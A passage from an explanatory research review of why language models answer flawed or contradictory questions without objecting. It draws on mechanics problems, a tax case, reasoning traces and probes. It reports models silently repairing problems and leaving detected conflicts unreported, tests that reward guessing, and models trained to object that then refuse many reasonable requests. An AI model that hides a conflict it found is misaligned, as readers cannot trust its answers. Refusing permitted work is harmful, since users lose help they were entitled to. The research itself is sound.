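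When a model is asked whether a question has faults, any direct reply has to be a verdict on the question. Under this explanation, GPT-4 caught far more faulty science questions when asked about faults than when asked for answers because the request had already determined whether the reply would be a verdict or an answer.

### What GPT-4 wrote instead of objecting

Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies. In each pair, GPT-4 had identified a fault when asked to look for one but had not mentioned it when asked to answer. Three patterns account for about 72% of the pairs:

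- Arithmetic before plausibility (about 35%). Several combined decks contain 543 club cards. Jake holds 561 clubs from them and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93, although nobody can take 561 cards from 543.
- Answering only the solvable part (about 25%). A question states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks how enthalpy, a measure of heat content, matters in metalworking. Quenching cools hot metal quickly and tempering reheats it gently. GPT-4 explained enthalpy and did not correct the false statement.
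- Preferring a helpful-sounding reply (about 12%). A garbled question asks for the uses of "synclines", which it describes as the folded rock layers where geologists look for oil. GPT-4 replied that their main use is in finding oil and gas. In fact, oil tends to collect in anticlines, which fold the other way.

Alice's case is closest to the card problem, since the arithmetic works whether or not the facts make sense. But these are patterns in finished replies, and each could have more than one cause. GPT-4 might calculate first because its opening words commit it to a calculation, or because nearly every word problem in its training had a numerical answer. Ahn and colleagues attribute the third pattern to a learned preference for being helpful, which is a different cause from writing token by token.

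### Training a model to choose first

Ahn and colleagues suspected that ordinary generation could not fully fix the problem, so they added an explicit choice at the start of the reply. Their method, DeIllusionLLM, uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, or on its own. It has four steps:

1. Give a model each of 14,408 training questions twice, once with a plain request for an answer and once with a question about faults. Keep both replies.
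2. Put a marker meaning "answer" before one reply and a marker meaning "diagnose" before the other. The diagnosis has a fixed format, with a verdict on the question's validity and a reason.
3. Train the model on both versions of every question.
4. When the trained model receives a new question with no hint about faults, it writes one of the markers and then continues with an answer or a diagnosis.

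A marker is only one token, so in normal training a long reply would swamp it. Ahn and colleagues therefore score the marker separately. For a reply with N tokens after the marker, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the target text, is

L = L(marker) + (1/N) × (sum of the losses on the N tokens).

The loss for a whole question is L(diagnosis) + 0.6 × L(answer), so diagnoses count for more than answers.

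One of the two versions was trained on replies from Qwen2.5-72B itself, and the other on replies from GPT. A model succeeded on a faulty question only if it identified the fault and did not answer a corrected version. The other two columns show accuracy on ordinary questions, 187 about cause and effect from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and 448 difficult science questions from GPQA.

| Model | Faulty questions | BBH | GPQA |
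|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 42.8% | 34.2% |
| DeIllusionLLM, from Qwen's replies | 67.8% | 41.7% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 69.5% | 34.2% |
| DeIllusionLLM, from GPT's replies | 42.7% | 69.0% | 38.8% |

Training Qwen on its own replies raised its success on faulty questions from 10.8% to 67.8%, though it gave about two fewer correct answers on BBH and one fewer on GPQA. Because the replies were its own, the gain didn't depend on knowledge about faults from a stronger model.

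### Did the trained model judge the question first?

The training data gives the model no basis for choosing between the markers, because every question appears with both. Every question had also been called faulty by at least one annotator, so the data includes no deliberate set of sound questions for contrast. The result therefore supports the token-by-token account less strongly than it appears to.

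The loss weights alone push the model towards a fixed mixture of the two markers. If p is the probability of the "diagnose" marker, the markers contribute −log p − 0.6 log(1 − p) to the loss. This is lowest at p = 1/1.6, or 62.5%, regardless of the question.

A large gain on faulty questions doesn't require a model that has learned to judge each question before choosing whether to diagnose or answer it. Suppose a model picked "diagnose" at random 62.5% of the time. If it caught 95% of faults when diagnosing, as Qwen does when asked directly about faults, and 10.8% when answering, as Qwen usually does, it would catch about 63% overall. That is close to the 67.8% that Ahn and colleagues measured. The estimate is rough, and the same calculation for the GPT version gives 68%, far above its actual 42.7%.

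The model chose "diagnose" more often on faulty questions than on BBH or GPQA. But BBH and GPQA also differ from the training questions in subject and format, so its choice may partly reflect those differences rather than whether a question was faulty.

The opening marker also didn't determine what the model wrote next. On faulty questions, the model began with the "answer" marker 45.9% of the time, but in more than half of those cases (25.1 of the 45.9 percentage points) it then wrote a diagnosis. On GPQA, every reply that began with the "diagnose" marker went on to answer the question. Such reversals should be rare if the opening marker committed a model to a task.

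The results by subject raise another difficulty. The version trained on GPT's replies beat GPT-4 by 23 points on earth science, 15 on biology and 14 on engineering, but scored three points lower on mathematics. A habit of calculating before checking should matter most in mathematics, so an explicit first choice should help there.

Some errors also remained after the training. In one question, an atom's first two electron levels are full, and the options for its total number of electrons are 2, 4 and 6. The right number is 10, but the model picked 6. (The paper gives 8, which counts only the second level.) In another question, gears weigh −2 kg and −5 kg, and the model treated the weights as positive. Ahn and colleagues attribute such errors partly to learned expectations, for instance that one of the options is correct or that an unexpected minus sign is a typo.

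Training a model on faulty inputs without matching sound ones can also make it object too often. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on more examples of rejecting false facts also rejected more true ones, and that adding examples of accepting true facts reduced the problem. DeIllusionLLM gave a diagnosis instead of an answer on about 13% of the BBH questions.

### Scoring that favours an answer

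The main rival explanation is that training teaches models to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests it examines mark each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p scores p points on average for answering and none for abstaining, so even a wild guess raises its expected score.

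They propose adding a penalty and stating it in the prompt. With a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, so the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to Alice's two possible filing statuses. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering $6,621 scores half a point on average. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess scores −4 on average.

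The argument applies even more directly to defective inputs. If a test contains only sound questions, checking for contradictions can't raise a model's score, and a false alarm loses a point. Tuning a model for high scores on such tests therefore favours assuming that the facts are consistent. But Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with invented facts, and their argument about scoring is theoretical. It shows which behaviour scores better, but it doesn't establish how much of the tax gap comes from training for that behaviour.

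Kalai and colleagues also question how much token-by-token writing can explain. Any probability distribution over whole replies can be written as a chain of next-token probabilities:

P(reply) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A model that first checks the facts and then answers or objects is one such distribution, so writing token by token doesn't rule out checking first, any more than speaking one word at a time stops a person from thinking ahead. They acknowledge that this argument ignores limits on computation. A model can do only a limited amount of processing before each token, so it may start writing before it has compared the relevant facts.

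### Requests the model knows to be illogical

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so a request to explain why one is safer than the other makes no sense. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models 50 such requests. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still complied every time, and Llama 3 8B complied 47 times. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but only 21 of the 50.

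When the prompt said that the model could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32, though the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also included a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs, the GPT models each rejected 47 and explained that the two names meant the same drug. The GPT models could already identify the problem, and for many of the requests they needed only permission to refuse.

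A lack of permission explains less of the tax result, because the solving prompt always allowed the models to return null. The four accurate models still did so for at most 15% of the contradictions. The pressure to comply was also weaker, because nobody asked the models to defend a falsehood about Alice.

Chen and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100% and Llama's from 30% to 99%. Both models also improved on requests about singers, writers and places. This training had no marker and no separate decision about the task, so models can learn to object without DeIllusionLLM's extra step.

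Over-rejection was a bigger problem than the paper's discussion suggests. The trained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama with only 12. Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals, but a tool that refused a quarter of reasonable requests would annoy most users.

### Reasoning training and abstention

If rewards for correct answers create the habit, more training with those rewards should make models abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing context or answers nobody knows. Replies counted as abstentions if they declined to answer directly, for example by pointing out a fault or expressing uncertainty.

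Two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions less often than the models they were built from. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B abstained on an average of 46% of these questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. The other reasoning model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, even though both reasoning models were slightly more accurate on answerable questions.

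When the researchers let s1.1 write longer reasoning traces, its accuracy rose, but its abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems stayed level or fell. This is hard to explain with the token-by-token account, because a longer trace gives a model more opportunity to detect a flaw in the question before answering. The tax study's results pose the same difficulty, since its four accurate models all reason before answering.

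Both reasoning models learned partly by imitating reasoning traces, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) come closer to isolating it in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They found that standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, could cut refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes refusal of unanswerable questions as straightforward to train.

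These experiments are better evidence about cause than the DeIllusionLLM result, because changing what the training rewarded changed the behaviour in both directions. Their main weakness for the tax question is that they mostly concern missing or ambiguous information, and none tests contradictory facts like Alice's on their own.

### What a base model should do

A base model has learned to predict text from a large corpus but has not yet gone through post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and earn rewards. The two explanations make different predictions about it:

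| Test | If token-by-token writing is the main cause | If training rewards are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base model given a defective problem | Answers about as often as after post-training | Objects more often than after training that rewards answers |
| Longer reasoning before the answer | More objections | Little change, or fewer |
| Rewards for objecting, with no separate first choice | Little improvement | Large improvement |

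The evidence on the last two rows favours rewards, but the evidence on base models is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Llama 3.1 base models and the Tülu 3 models built on them, which were published at each stage of post-training. The table shows the average abstention rate on questions where a model should abstain.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
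| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After imitating example replies | 43% | 57% |
| After training on preferred replies | 53% | 67% |
| After rewards for verifiably correct answers | 51% | 66% |

Training with rewards for correct answers lowered abstention by only one or two points, and the finished models abstained more than the base models. So post-training as a whole didn't create the failure to abstain. It did reduce abstention on questions that lacked necessary context, and most of that drop came during the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies covered too few questions of this kind.

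A base model may also answer a faulty problem without any reward for doing so. Textbooks and websites contain many sound problems followed by solutions, so a model that predicts such text will tend to continue a problem with a solution. Post-training could then strengthen this tendency. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found something similar when models agree with a user's wrong opinion. The mechanism was also present in the base model, and its strongest components had more than twice the effect after post-training.

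Base models are hard to compare fairly, though, because their answers may not reflect what they represent internally. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes base models that answered "False" to almost every negated statement, even though their internal activity distinguished the true statements from the false. Post-training corrected the answers. A base model that calculated Alice's tax might likewise represent the conflict but have no tendency to report it.

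### Early commitment may itself be learned

The two explanations can also be combined. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on short factual questions. The tuned models committed to an answer at the first token, while the base models wrote filler first and committed later. Both kinds of model write token by token, so at least some of the early commitment comes from instruction tuning.

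When models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) were given questions that didn't say whom or what they were about, they usually either asked for clarification or answered as if the question were complete. Only 27 of their 471 attempted answers (5.7%) first stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Models would behave this way if they chose the task before judging the question, but also if their training examples were all either plain answers or plain requests for clarification.

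Results from newer models are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary generation needs an added decision step. In Yang and Wang's main set of 30 impossible mechanics problems, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each rejected all 30 without being warned that a problem might be flawed. Opus 4.8 rejected seven and Sonnet 5 rejected three. The newer models may be more capable, better trained to object, or both. The calculation can also expose the flaw in these problems, but not in Alice's case.

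A small change to the tax study could separate the effect of order from the effect of being asked. The reply would have two fields, one for the tax and one for whether the facts conflict, and half the runs would put the conflict field first. If early commitment matters, models with reasoning switched off should report more conflicts when the conflict field comes first. If only the request for a verdict matters, the order should make little difference.

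### People answer flawed questions too

Psychologists have found many cases in which people fail to check a premise before proceeding, although Ahn and colleagues say that people, unlike language models, typically do check. Erickson and Mattson, in *From Words to Meaning* (1981), asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and most people answered "two" although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Around the same time, researchers in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers. The pupils seem to have learned this habit at school, where problems nearly always have answers, while the Moses illusion depends more on how closely people compare a question with what they know. Reder and Kusbit, in *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991), found that people still missed many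 of the wrong names after being told to watch for them. Dewolf, Van Dooren and colleagues (2014) gave pupils word problems for which routine arithmetic produces an unrealistic answer, and a warning did not make their answers more realistic. Language models seem to respond more strongly to such instructions, since one sentence about checking the premises helped every model in Li and colleagues' mathematics test.

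## Third explanation: the model notices the defect but does not report it

The first two explanations suggest why a model calculating Alice's tax might never compare the two sentences about filing. But a model could also compare them, detect the conflict, and still return $6,621.

For a contradiction to stop the wrong figure, the model has to do three things:

1. Notice the conflict.
2. Decide that it rules out an answer.
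3. Report this where the reader or program will look.

A failure at any step can produce the same $6,621. A model might see both filing sentences and treat one as a slip, or it might mention the conflict only in prose that the tax software ignores. Better detection would fix neither failure. ("Notice" here means only that the conflict shows up in what the model writes or in its internal activity.)

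### A beam with an impossible gauge reading

Yang and Wang's engineering study is the best evidence on this explanation because it measures separately whether a model states a flaw and whether it rejects the problem. The main set has 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a consistent version, which has a solution, and a flawed version, in which one changed value or assumption makes the situation impossible. The consistent version tests whether a model can do the mechanics at all.

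The pairs cover five kinds of problem, with six pairs of each. One kind is the beam with the contradictory gauge reading. In its consistent twin, the gauge reads 3.49 mm upward, in agreement with the loads, which lift the beam's left end off the bed. In the flawed twin, it reads 2.84 mm downward. In the other four kinds, the flawed twin has:

- a beam loaded beyond the point at which it collapses
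- a curved strip that is meant to snap from one shape to another but is too shallow to do so
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it would burst
- a disk that supposedly still grips its shaft after a spin test that would have loosened it

Two independent numerical methods had to agree to within one part in a million on every answer. For three of the five kinds, Yang and Wang also confirmed every flaw with OpenSees, an established structural simulation program.

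The prompt was an ordinary request for a solution, with no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it gave the second status or withheld a required answer. Four models handled the flawed beam problem in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra reported "cannot solve" and explained that the loads would raise the end by about 3.49 mm, which contradicts the gauge.
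- Fable 5.1 pointed out the same conflict, set the gauge reading aside, solved the rest of the problem and reported "solved".
- Sonnet 5 looked at the gauge reading and concluded that it "directly confirms the left end remains in contact".
- Haiku 4.5 took 2.84 mm as the movement of the beam's end and built its answer on that.

Only GPT-6 Astra completed all three steps. Fable 5.1 noticed the conflict but did not treat it as a reason to reject the problem. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 did not get past the first step.

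### Rejecting a flaw and stating it

The table shows what ten of the 14 models did with the 30 flawed twins. The last column includes wrong conclusions, replies in which the model never examined the flaw, and calls that produced no usable answer.

| Model | Rejected | Stated the flaw but reported "solved" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
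| Fable 5.1 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 26 |

GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected all 30. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 flawed twins, but they stated the flaw in all 12 replies, so the third explanation covers every miss by these three models in the set.

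This explanation accounts for a much smaller share of the older models' misses. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of its 23 misses, and Sonnet 5 in two of its 27. Sonnet 5's most common failure, on 14 of the 30 problems, was to draw the wrong conclusion from a check that should have revealed the flaw. Across all 14 models, the flaw was stated in only 26 of the 131 misses. The models may have noticed it more often, because the coding covered only their replies, not any reasoning they left out.

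Two AI models, GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, sorted the misses without knowing which model had written each reply. They agreed closely, but no human expert checked their labels, and both models were also among those tested.

In 11 of the 12 misses by the three recent models, the model's numbers matched a repaired version of the problem that could exist. Eight of these were beam problems in which the model ignored the gauge and gave the correct answer for the remaining data. In another two, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load with the largest one the beam could carry. In the twelfth miss, the model pointed out that the load exceeded the collapse load, but used it anyway and returned a number that describes no possible state of the beam. Opus 4.8 did this more often, in five of the eight misses where it stated the flaw.

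A rejection doesn't prove that a model noticed a flaw, either. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed twins and 14 consistent ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models made 279 rejections and named the planted flaw in 275 of them. Ten of those 13 never rejected a consistent twin.

The result for the three recent models is weaker on easier problems. Yang and Wang also tested 20 pairs of standard single-topic problems, with flaws such as missing or contradictory data. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 23 of their 60 flawed twins and stated the flaw in only 11 of those misses. One possible reason is that calculating the beam's movement exposes the conflict. Calculating Alice's tax does not, so her case may be closer to the easier set, where the same models more often gave no sign of having noticed the flaw.

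### A status field that offers "flawed"

"Cannot solve" is an awkward answer for a model that has found a flaw and solved a repaired version of the problem. Yang and Wang therefore tried another format that offered the choices "solved" and "flawed", with space for the type of defect and a reason. They did not add an instruction to check the problem. They ran this format and reran the original on four Anthropic models.

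| Model | Flawed twins rejected: original format | Flawed twins rejected: new format | Consistent twins solved: original format | Consistent twins solved: new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

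(A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short, and six of its 16 calls on flawed twins in the original format ended without a reply.)

The new format raised rejection in all four models, and the increase was statistically significant in all but Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. But three models solved fewer consistent twins. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each wrongly rejected two consistent twins in the new format, and Sonnet 5.5 rejected none, so false alarms explain only part of the drop. Most of it came from wrong or missing answers, and it is unclear why the format would cause them. With so few problems, some of the drop may be due to chance.

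The benefit and the drawback both affect the number of pairs in which a model solved the consistent twin and rejected the flawed one. That number rose from 12 to 30 for Opus 5, from 8 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 0 to 7 for Sonnet 5, but fell from 26 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

These rates also proved unstable in the fresh run. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same 30 flawed twins in three earlier runs with the original prompt. About a day later it rejected 12, although it still solved nearly all the consistent twins. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or whether Opus 5 varies more between runs than they saw in the first three. Nobody coded the new replies, so it is also unknown whether Opus 5 stated the flaw in its replies to the 18 twins it didn't reject.

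Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 plausibly noticed the flaws in the first run and only needed a suitable label, since they stated the flaw in every miss. That explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.8, which left the flaw unstated in 15 of its 23 misses and still rejected all 30 flawed twins in the new format. A model that reads a list of defect types learns that defects are possible and what they look like, so the new format probably prompted checking as well as changing what the models reported. A cleaner test would replace "cannot solve" with "flawed" and change nothing else.

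### Instruction or format?

Yang and Wang tested the instruction to check and the new format separately in a smaller experiment with nine of the pairs and five Anthropic models. The table pools the five models, so each prompt has 45 replies to flawed twins.

| Prompt | Flawed twins rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 45 |
| Instruction to check, original format | 43 of 45 |
| New format, no instruction | 43 of 45 |
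| Both | 44 of 45 |

The instruction and the format may differ in effect despite their equal scores, because both scores are so close to the maximum that a difference would not show. The researchers also ran the two middle conditions about a day and a half after the other two, and results varied over time even with the prompt unchanged. For example, Opus 5 rejected three, six and nine of the same nine flawed twins in its three earlier runs. The evidence for the new format is better because the later comparison ran both formats over the same period, but the instruction has not been tested this way.

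Another complication is that the instruction addressed both noticing a defect and acting on it, since it told models to look for defects and not to solve a flawed problem. When it worked, models used the old "cannot solve" status without difficulty, so the label can't have been much of an obstacle once a model had been told what to do about a flaw.

### Conflicts that stay in the reasoning

Reasoning traces give a more direct view of what a model noticed before it answered. Li and colleagues published one from DeepSeek-R1 for a math problem in which Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half a skein. The question is how much they used altogether. A skein is 364 yards, so Mariah used 91 yards, but an added sentence gives her share as 182 yards.

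DeepSeek-R1 found the conflict and returned to it several times. It considered whether the problem contained a misprint or whether the fraction was there to distract. It wrote "So that contradicts", then decided that it was probably meant to ignore the fraction. The final answer gives Mariah 182 yards, "which is half of a skein", and a total of 364. It doesn't mention the quarter skein or the model's choice to ignore it. Without the added sentence, the total would be 273.

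This is a clear case of the third explanation, but Li and colleagues show only a few such traces and don't count how often they occur. They suggest that o3-mini and o4-mini also detect conflicts without reporting them. Part of their evidence is that both models report few flaws unprompted but many when told to look. The same pattern would appear if the models looked for flaws only when told to. In Fan and colleagues' test of missing premises, DeepSeek-R1 frequently expressed doubts, which is stronger evidence that this model often notices a defect without abstaining.

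Yan and colleagues measured how often this happens, using their pictures with hidden problems. They asked each model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another, then scored the sections separately. GPT-4o's reasoning dealt with the hidden problem in 40.9% of cases and its answer in 17.7%, a gap of about 23 points. The gap for o3 was 14.5 points. For the four open models it was close to zero, because their reasoning rarely mentioned a problem that their answers left out. Those models mostly seem not to have noticed the problems.

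Contradictions account for much of the gap. On web pages with conflicting facts, it was 37.5 points for GPT-4o and 34.9 for o3. In the other three categories, o3's gap was at most about one point, so contradictions account for essentially all of its overall gap. It is difficult to answer a question about a missing object without saying that the object is missing, but a model can describe a lipstick using either of two conflicting brand names and never mention the conflict. The first explanation describes contradictions in general this way.

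The two marked sections may have created part of GPT-4o's gap. With the plain instruction, which didn't ask for separate sections, 35.4% of its replies dealt with the hidden problem. That is not far below the 40.9% for its reasoning sections and twice the 17.7% for its answer sections. GPT-4o may have noticed about as many problems as before but written its warnings in the reasoning section. Anyone who read the whole reply would still see them, but a program that reads only the answer section would get fewer warnings than with the plain instruction.

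Traces are stronger evidence that a model noticed a conflict than that it didn't. DeepSeek-R1 could not have written about the 182 yards without processing the conflict in some form. A trace that never mentions a conflict may be incomplete, since models don't necessarily write down everything that affects their answers.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can also look for signs of a defect in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the activations whether, for example, a question has an answer.

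Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems that were unanswerable because, for example, key information was missing or a condition was unrealistic. They instructed the models in the prompt to reply "I don't know" to such problems, but the models did so for only 17% to 54% of them. In the other cases, the models invented what they needed or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

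The researchers trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most classified over 80% of problems correctly by the end. So the activations contained information about answerability even when the final answer showed no sign of it. But the model may already have written in its reasoning that something was missing, so some of what the probes detected could be doubts visible in the text.

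Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning of models that had failed to abstain and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model had run out of space, it correctly answered "I don't know" at least once when interrupted, though a long trace offers many chances to do so. On average, these models gave that answer less often, and with less confidence, than on problems where they did abstain. This looks more like a weak leaning towards abstention than a firm conclusion left unreported, which would put the failure at the second step.

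In another version, the interruption was a request to explain why the problem was unanswerable. Many of the explanations were correct, but the request revealed that the problem had a flaw, so this version, like the tax check, shows what a model can find when told to look.

Liu and colleagues monitored the internal signal during reasoning and prompted the models to abstain when it suggested a problem was unanswerable. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points. An outside system could therefore use the signal, but this doesn't show that the models had been using it themselves.

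In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on multi-step arithmetic problems in which the answer to an earlier step had been replaced with a wrong one. Given one text with such an error and one without, a probe picked out the one with the error more than 98% of the time, and more than 91% of the time for kinds of error that were absent from its training. Yet the models running without a reasoning stage never expressed doubt in their replies.

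The same probe could not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. It was right 47% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers had the models redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error on 32% to 39% of the problems instead of 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues conclude that the information is present, but they do not claim that it influences what the model writes. If nothing later in the computation uses the signal, it is misleading to call it knowledge that the model failed to report.

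These results may not carry over to contradictions like Alice's, either. The problems Liu and colleagues used mostly lack information, and the errors Goel and colleagues studied are in solutions, not in the facts of a problem. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests probes on several kinds of unanswerable question, including those that lack information and those whose answers nobody can know, but none with two conflicting facts. It also notes that earlier probes for unanswerable questions worked across several reading tests, while probes for a model's own errors did not transfer to every task. A probe trained on problems with missing numbers might therefore fail to detect that a problem gives two conflicting filing statuses.

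### When is a repaired answer good enough?

Fable 5.1's reply to the beam problem counts as a miss in the engineering study, but many engineers would be glad to have it. It identifies the bad reading and gives the correct answer for everything else, which is more useful than a bare "cannot solve".

Researchers disagree about how to score a reply that points out the contradiction, picks one side and answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the school's two ratios. Li and colleagues count it as a success, Shi and colleagues' spreadsheet test would give it half a point, and Yang and Wang would give it nothing. The same behaviour can therefore receive very different scores for handling contradictions.

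The right score depends partly on whether a person or a program reads the reply. All 11 repairs by Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 had the status "solved". Six were also explained in a structured field for reasons, so a program designed to check that field could have found the warning. The other five were explained only in the prose, where an engineer would find the warning but a program would not.

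It also matters whether the remaining facts support one particular repair. Without the gauge reading, the beam problem has a single solution, but setting the reading aside is still a judgement about which evidence to trust. On a real site, a gauge reading that differs from the calculated value might mean that someone has bolted the beam down, in which case the calculation needs to change. An engineer can check the beam, but only if the reply mentions the conflict.

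Nothing in Alice's case favours either filing status. A model that assumed separate filing and said so would do better than one that guessed silently, but its figure might still be wrong by more than $2,000. A more useful reply would give $6,621 for separate filing and $4,382 for joint filing, and ask which status is right. The turbine disk question can't be answered this way. The test would have destroyed the disk, so any figure for the stresses left in it is meaningless, even with a warning.

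When a model repairs a defective problem without saying so, it fails every reader. Li and colleagues call this "deciding on behalf of the user". Someone who receives DeepSeek-R1's total of 364 yards can't tell that the problem had two possible answers or that the model chose between them, so they have no reason to check whether 364 is the answer they wanted.

### What the tax solvers may have noticed

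The tax study can't show at which step its solvers failed, because Sadowski and Chudziak recorded only the final answers. GPT-5 mini could have returned $6,621 without ever comparing the two filing sentences. It could also have compared them and dismissed one as a mistake, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the yarn. Or it could have recognized the contradiction and left it out only because there was nowhere to write a warning.

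The input check shows that GPT-5 mini can recognise most of the contradictions when asked about them in a separate call, but not that it recognised them while calculating. The engineering results don't settle whether it did, because the models differ and the beam calculation helps to expose the flaw. The older models in that study show that failing to notice is common too.

Saving the reasoning traces under the original solving prompt would help most, starting with Kimi K2.5, which writes a trace and never returned null for a contradiction. If both filing statuses often appeared in its traces before it settled on one, the failure would lie in the decision or the report. If it went straight to the separate-filing rates, that would suggest, less conclusively, that it hadn't noticed the conflict. Reasoning models also wrote much more when given flawed mathematics problems, so a similar increase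 in trace length on the contradictory tax cases would suggest that the conflict had some effect.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without a reasoning trace, so researchers would need another way to tell whether they noticed the defect. One option is to add a second output field for comments, which the tax software could ignore. If a model put $6,621 in one field and a remark about the filing status in the other, that would show it had noticed. But a place to report problems can also prompt a model to look for them, as the engineering study found with its new status field. A comment field might therefore lead the model to notice defects it would otherwise have missed, and researchers would then overestimate how often it notices them without the field.

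## Adding an input check to a working system

A tax service can keep GPT-5 mini's $6,621 off Alice's return without knowing why the model overlooks the filing conflict. It can run the input check beside the solver and let the check overrule the answer. Sadowski and Chudziak call this a contradiction gate, and it has three steps:

1. Give the model the statute, facts and question, and keep the number or null it returns.
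2. In a separate call, give the same model the same text and ask only whether the facts are sufficient and consistent.
3. If the second call returns "contradiction", replace the answer with null. Otherwise pass on the solver's answer unchanged.

The two calls can run at the same time, so the gate adds cost but little delay. The gate ignores the label "missing", which the check gives to most sound cases. The table shows the percentage of contradictory inputs on which each model abstained, with and without the gate, and how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on clean inputs with the gate.

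| Model | Abstention: solver alone | Abstention: with gate | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2 | 77.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8 | 77.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2 | 78.4 | 0.0 |

Among the four accurate models, adding the check cut the share of contradictory inputs that still got the original answer from 63–76% to 11–15%. GPT-5 mini lost the most accuracy because its check wrongly flagged about five of the 91 sound cases, nearly all of which it had solved. Claude's check flagged four sound cases without lowering its measured accuracy, but only because Claude hadn't answered any of them correctly.

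Sadowski and Chudziak built the gate to test whether detection could be turned into abstention, and don't propose it as a finished product. A real service should at least keep the explanation that comes with the label. A clerk who sees only a null has to reread Alice's file to find out that it has her filing both ways and work out what to ask her.

### When the gate pays

The gate stops some unsupported answers and withholds some good ones, so its value depends on how common contradictions are. Let p be the share of inputs that are contradictory, B the abstention the gate adds on those inputs, and C the clean accuracy it loses. If answering a contradictory case does as much harm as withholding a correct answer, the gate pays when

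p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

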